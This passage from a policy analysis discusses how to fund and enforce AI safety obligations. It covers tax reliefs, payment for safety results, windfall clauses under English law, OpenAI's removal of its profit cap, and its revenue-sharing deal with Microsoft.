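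The rules would also have to say which computing counts. The American research credit covers some payments for renting computers, but only if somebody else owns and operates them away from the company's premises. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* argues that the credit should also cover capacity that a company reserves for its own use in a provider's data centre. A tax relief for safety spending that excluded such computing would favour safety work that relies more on staff than on chips.

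Outside auditors with technical training could check more than a tax inspector could. They could compare the safety team's computing logs with the company's claim, and read project plans to see whether the company had approved the work for its commercial value. The tax authority should choose the auditors, because an auditor who depends on the developer for fees has a reason to be lenient. Hiring experts to prepare a claim does not replace an outside audit. NotLtd reports that British claims prepared with specialist agents were slightly less likely to comply with the rules.

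Publishing the findings lets other researchers judge whether the work was worthwhile and lets rival developers use the results. Publication works badly for security research, where the details could help an attacker.

A government could also pay developers for safety results, such as a model's score in an independent test of whether it helps people make weapons, regardless of what they spent. In AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel suggests a related approach, in which governments would favour verified-safe systems when they buy AI. Paying for results can reward a developer for delaying a release or leaving out a feature, which a deduction for costs would not, and developers gain nothing by relabelling other spending as safety spending.

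But payment for results puts more risk on the developer. Suppose a new safety method costs $10 million to develop and has a one in ten chance of working. A relief that covers half the cost pays $5 million whether or not the method works. A payment only for success would have to be $50 million to be worth as much on average, and a young company might run out of money before it succeeded. The payment would also reward work only on dangers that can already be measured. A developer that trained its model to pass the test would collect as much as one that had made its model safer, so the evaluators would have to keep the test questions secret and change them often.

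## Making the obligation hold

A developer that expects never to pay a levy will make the same safety decisions as if there were none. In the earlier example, a 50% levy on future profit made the owners turn down a $700 million precaution that would have been worth $1 billion to them without the levy. If they see only a one in five chance of having to pay, the levy affects their decision as a certain 10% levy would. The precaution is then worth $900 million to them, and they go ahead with it.

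Weak enforcement removes most of the benefit of a levy. In the race model, a pledge of half the prize raised the winner's safety from 0.40 to 0.72. If both companies think there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, it rises only to 0.51. Rivals' beliefs also matter. If the follower expects to keep its own pledge but thinks the leader will break its pledge, the winner's safety is 0.45, even if the leader means to pay.

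Bova and colleagues found that developers may prefer to stay in a clause during the race, because it makes the race safer. A developer that has won no longer has that reason. It can try to pay less through its accounts, or it can break the obligation, dispute it in court or persuade somebody to change it.

### A search for loopholes worth trillions

A critic of the windfall clause argued in 2020 that its drafters would be hopelessly outspent. If a company that had signed the clause made a profit of $11 trillion one year, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of the clause for that year alone. But the drafters have to write the clause now, before a windfall that may never come, and even $10 million, a millionth of what the company could spend, would be a very large budget for drafting a contract.

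The critic looked for legal battles in which one side outspent the other by a million to one, and offered two for comparison. American states sued the big tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers and won $206 billion, payable over 25 years. The states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion, so at a million to one the companies would have had about $8,000 for their defense. In 1990, McDonald's sued two British campaigners, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, for libel in Britain. They got no legal aid and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars, a ratio still below a thousand to one. The critic concluded that nobody knows whether a contract could survive a legal attack on the scale a windfall could fund.

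The $10 trillion figure assumes the clause takes everything above $1 trillion, as in Bostrom's original version. If world output were $100 trillion, the company would owe about $2.3 trillion under the windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. That lowers the ratio to 230,000 to one, still far higher than in either case.

A bigger weakness is that the ratio compares the cost of writing a contract with the cost of disputing it, while the two cases compare what opposing sides spent on the same dispute. Once the windfall arrives, the recipient will have a claim worth trillions and may be able to borrow against it to hire lawyers. The drafters don't have to match the company's spending, but they do have to write a contract that gives the recipient a good case.

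Legal spending also has diminishing returns. After a company has hired the best lawyers and searched all the evidence, the outcome depends mainly on the judge and the facts. The libel case partly supports this reply. McDonald's spent perhaps a hundred times as much as the campaigners, who lost and had to pay £40,000, but the judge still upheld some of their claims.

The recipient's incentive and means to sue matter more. If a developer owed $1,000 each to a billion people, none of them would sue alone, though a class action might bring them together. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggested naming only a few recipients, perhaps just one. A single body owed $1 trillion would have a strong reason to sue. It would also need money before the windfall to monitor the developer's accounts and to act quickly if the developer tried to sell a model. The developer could provide this money as an endowment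 when it signs.

A clause could also require the developer to pay the recipient's legal costs if the recipient wins. That would make it easier to find lawyers and lenders, but the recipient would still need funds to start the case, because the money would arrive only at the end. Lenders to ordinary companies protect themselves with covenants, which are side promises about how the borrower will behave. A windfall clause could include several of these, such as a duty to keep accounts in a set form, to compensate the recipient for losses and to keep the same legal domicile.

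Another proposal is to turn the right to windfall payments into a security that investors can buy and sell. Investors who owned it would have the money and the motive to enforce payment. If the developer broke its promise early, the security's price would be public evidence of what the promise was worth. But the charity that sold the security would give up the windfall to investors in exchange for a modest sum now.

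### When breaking the promise is cheaper

Even a recipient with good lawyers depends on what a court is willing to order. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis whose author shelved the project in 2023, concludes that English courts might leave the clause practically unenforceable. The author was a law student and asked for a barrister's opinion, so this conclusion should be read as a possible risk rather than settled law.

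Suppose a developer owes $100 billion under the clause. If it refuses to pay, it will spend $2 billion on lawyers and have a 70% chance of losing and paying in full. Refusing then costs it $72 billion on average, which is $28 billion less than paying. Paying at once would be cheaper only if its chance of losing were above 98%. Lawyers call refusing to pay in such a case an efficient breach. The calculation leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and its standing with governments and staff, which might be large for a company that had just become the richest in history.

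The recipient's position is worse if the developer breaks the promise before the windfall, for example by selling its best model to a company that hasn't signed. English courts usually award damages, which are meant to put the victim where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. When the loss depends on something that might have happened, the judge estimates how likely it was. Suppose the clause would have paid $500 billion and the true chance of a windfall was 10%. The recipient has lost $50 billion on average, but a judge who puts the chance at 1% will award $5 billion, and one who considers a windfall "remote speculation" will award nothing.

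O'Keefe and colleagues, who support the clause, argue that companies can afford to sign it, and that their directors may lawfully do so, because a windfall is so unlikely. A developer in court could use the same argument to show that the recipient has lost very little. This defence no longer works once the company has earned the profits and the payment is overdue.

A court can order specific performance, which means a party must do what it promised rather than pay damages. English courts generally refuse if damages would be adequate, and they may find them adequate when the promise is to pay money. They also refuse if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with a third party that had acted in good faith. A buyer that did not know about the clause could therefore keep the model.

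The same author proposed several repairs:

- The recipient should give the developer something in return, so that the promise is more than a gift.
- The contract should name specific performance as the main remedy. A court would probably not feel bound by this, but it might deter the developer.
- A panel of experts chosen in advance, and not a judge, should estimate the chance of a windfall.
- The developer should pay in a unique class of shares that nobody can buy on the market. English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable, so they are more likely to order a company to hand them over.

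Payment in shares looks like the most useful option, but a developer can promise shares only if its constitution lets it issue them. Getting that permission may require a vote by shareholders who would rather not share a windfall. If an expert panel were used instead, the developer would want sceptics on it and would know more about its own models than any of the panel's members. A contract clause stating that a windfall is a realistic prospect could lead to enormous damages, so a court might strike it out as a penalty.

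The drafters can't rely on good faith to cover what the contract leaves out. O'Keefe and colleagues count on the duty of good faith that American law implies in contracts, but English judges rarely imply one and tend to interpret written ones narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends explaining the clause's purpose at the start of the contract and adding specific prohibitions. One could bar the developer from exchanging rights in a model for another company's shares without a day's notice, so that the recipient of the payments has time to ask a court to stop the deal. A developer can also choose another country's law for the contract, though it will presumably prefer one that suits it.

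### OpenAI's cap on returns

No company has yet faced a windfall clause in court, but OpenAI once made a similar promise. In March 2019, it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. If an investor had put in $10 million and its share of the profits came to $3 billion, it would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $2 billion.

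The 100-times limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall. Fortune (2019) noted that Microsoft was not in the first round, so the 100-times limit never applied to OpenAI's largest backer. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

In a May 2025 letter to staff, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also wanted easier access to capital. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual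 structure. The article also points out that an earlier press report had described one of the company's funding rounds as oversubscribed.

The change took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that all owners now hold the same kind of stock, with no limit on what they can earn. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

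Whether the public lost by this depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The caps on later investors' returns are not public, so the table uses an assumed combined cap of $1 trillion for everyone other than the nonprofit. It excludes the extra shares and any later dilution of the 26%.

| Total value that OpenAI's owners receive | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the stock |
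|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On this assumption, the nonprofit does better under the new terms unless OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. It gave up its claim on a windfall in return for a share of more ordinary success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and technical work on society's resilience to AI, so some of the money may reach safety sooner than under the caps. But investors who had reached their cap would have gained nothing from a faster or riskier release, and now they gain at every level of profit.

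OpenAI could remove its profit cap without a loophole. The excess profits were owed to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so the same board could act for both sides. The outsiders with power to object were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control but removed the cap.

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its wider change from a nonprofit into a business. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a victory could have sent up to $150 billion to the Foundation. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached, so there was no charitable trust to enforce. The company also denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever (PBS, 2026). In May 2026 the jury rejected the claims after two hours because Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the time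 limit was three years, that the judge agreed with the jury, and that neither ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

A windfall clause may have to last for decades, so its drafters would need to deal with each of these defences. They should state in writing that the promise is binding, name an outside body that can enforce it, and require the developer to report any change that might be a breach. The time limit should run from that report.

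### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI also owes Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, so their agreement is a private revenue levy with a powerful recipient. The companies have announced changes to its terms.

| Announcement | How long OpenAI pays | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The contract runs through 2030 | Each company pays the other a share |
| October 2025 | Until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI | OpenAI makes the payments over a longer period |
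| April 2026 | Through 2030, whatever the technology does | Same percentage, but with a limit on the total; Microsoft stops paying |

Microsoft's statements of January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026 each gave a different set of terms with OpenAI. On February 27, 2026, the two companies jointly described the revenue share as unchanged, but they changed it two months later. None of these statements gives the percentage or the limit on total payments. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put the rate at 20%, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* gives the reported limit in its title.

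The October terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early, because the payments would then stop, and gave Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. The April terms removed this problem. A levy that ended at a technical milestone would likewise reward a developer for rushing towards it, and a levy that began at one would reward the developer for denying that it had been reached.

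The limit on total payments changes the incentive to spend on safety. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion limit after $190 billion of shared revenue. If it is sure to get there before the agreement ends, an extra sale today brings payments forward without increasing their total. Under an ordinary 20% revenue levy, spending $100 million on safety to gain $120 million of sales is unprofitable, because the company pays $24 million of those sales in levy. If the company is sure to reach the limit, the same programme only moves that $24 million forward, which costs about $2 million if it is paid a year early, so the programme is still worth running. If the company doesn't expect to reach the limit, the full 20% still counts against the programme.

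Outsiders can't easily check the payments. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026 records $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, and *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter. The annual figure includes both the revenue share and OpenAI's other business with Microsoft, such as its purchases of computing. A levy contract should require the developer to publish its payments separately.

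Microsoft got something for each concession. The October agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them. A charity waiting for a windfall would lack the leverage Microsoft has as a supplier and part-owner that OpenAI can't easily do without.

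OpenAI's two promises are weak evidence about how other companies would behave, because they come from a single, unusual company. But in both cases the parties rewrote the deal as the sums grew, with the recipient's consent and apparently without any breach. Drafters who worry only about loopholes may therefore neglect the likelier danger that the recipient will agree to weaker terms. A recipient with a disputed claim to $100 billion might accept $40 billion to avoid ten years in court. A clause could require a court or an attorney general to approve any such settlement.

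### Contract or statute

A legislature can repeal or weaken a tax by a simple majority, whereas a contract can't change unless the recipient agrees. Britain, for example, has repeatedly rewritten the reliefs in its oil and gas levy. That makes a tax less reliable over the decades a windfall might take to arrive. But a legislature can also close a loophole soon after a company finds it, without the company's consent. This is the best answer to the problem of the small drafting budget, because lawmakers don't have to foresee every trick.

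A tax law can also penalise non-payment by charging more than the sum owed, whereas English courts will not enforce a contract term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the recipient's legitimate interest. If a company that withholds $100 billion has a 60% chance of having to pay it, a penalty of two thirds of that sum raises the expected cost of withholding from $60 billion to $100 billion.

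Neither form is easy to enforce across borders. A contract can cover the signatory's profits everywhere, but the recipient must find a court with power over the company's assets. Courts in one country generally don't collect another country's taxes unless a treaty requires it. Disputes over where profit belongs can also take decades. According to Microsoft's annual report, the American tax authority wants another $28.9 billion, plus penalties and interest, for the years 2004 to 2013, mainly over prices charged between Microsoft's own subsidiaries. Microsoft was still contesting the claim in June 2026. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar payable in 20 years costs a company only 15 cents today, so a levy that takes decades to collect affects present decisions very little unless the government charges interest on late payments.

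Taxes are more exposed to lobbying than contracts are. If a levy would cost a developer $10 billion a year, a $500 million campaign with a one in ten chance of delaying it by a year would bring the company a net gain of $500 million on average. American companies have already obtained exemptions from the global minimum tax and the US minimum tax. Companies could still lobby against a contract, because a government can pass a law that overrides it.

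Competition law may give developers another way to escape a windfall clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if developers publicly urged one another to sign such clauses, the British competition authority might treat this as collusion. The clauses would then be void in English law, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The author thinks this unlikely but advises developers not to publicise their signatures. Secrecy would make the clauses less useful for slowing a race, since a clause can reassure rivals only if they know about it. It would also make it easier for somebody to buy a model in good faith, unaware of the clause. A public register run by the recipient might solve both problems, and a statute requiring every developer to sign would remove the suspicion of collusion.

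The recipient could also take its shares at the start, under a contract or a law. It would then own property rather than a promise, so the developer couldn't escape the obligation by refusing to pay. New share issues would still reduce the recipient's portion of a later windfall. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from 32.5% before recent funding rounds to roughly 27% after the restructuring and about 25% by June 2026. To keep its percentage, the recipient would need a right to matching new shares, as in the Sanders bill. That right would have the same drawback for developers that have to raise money.
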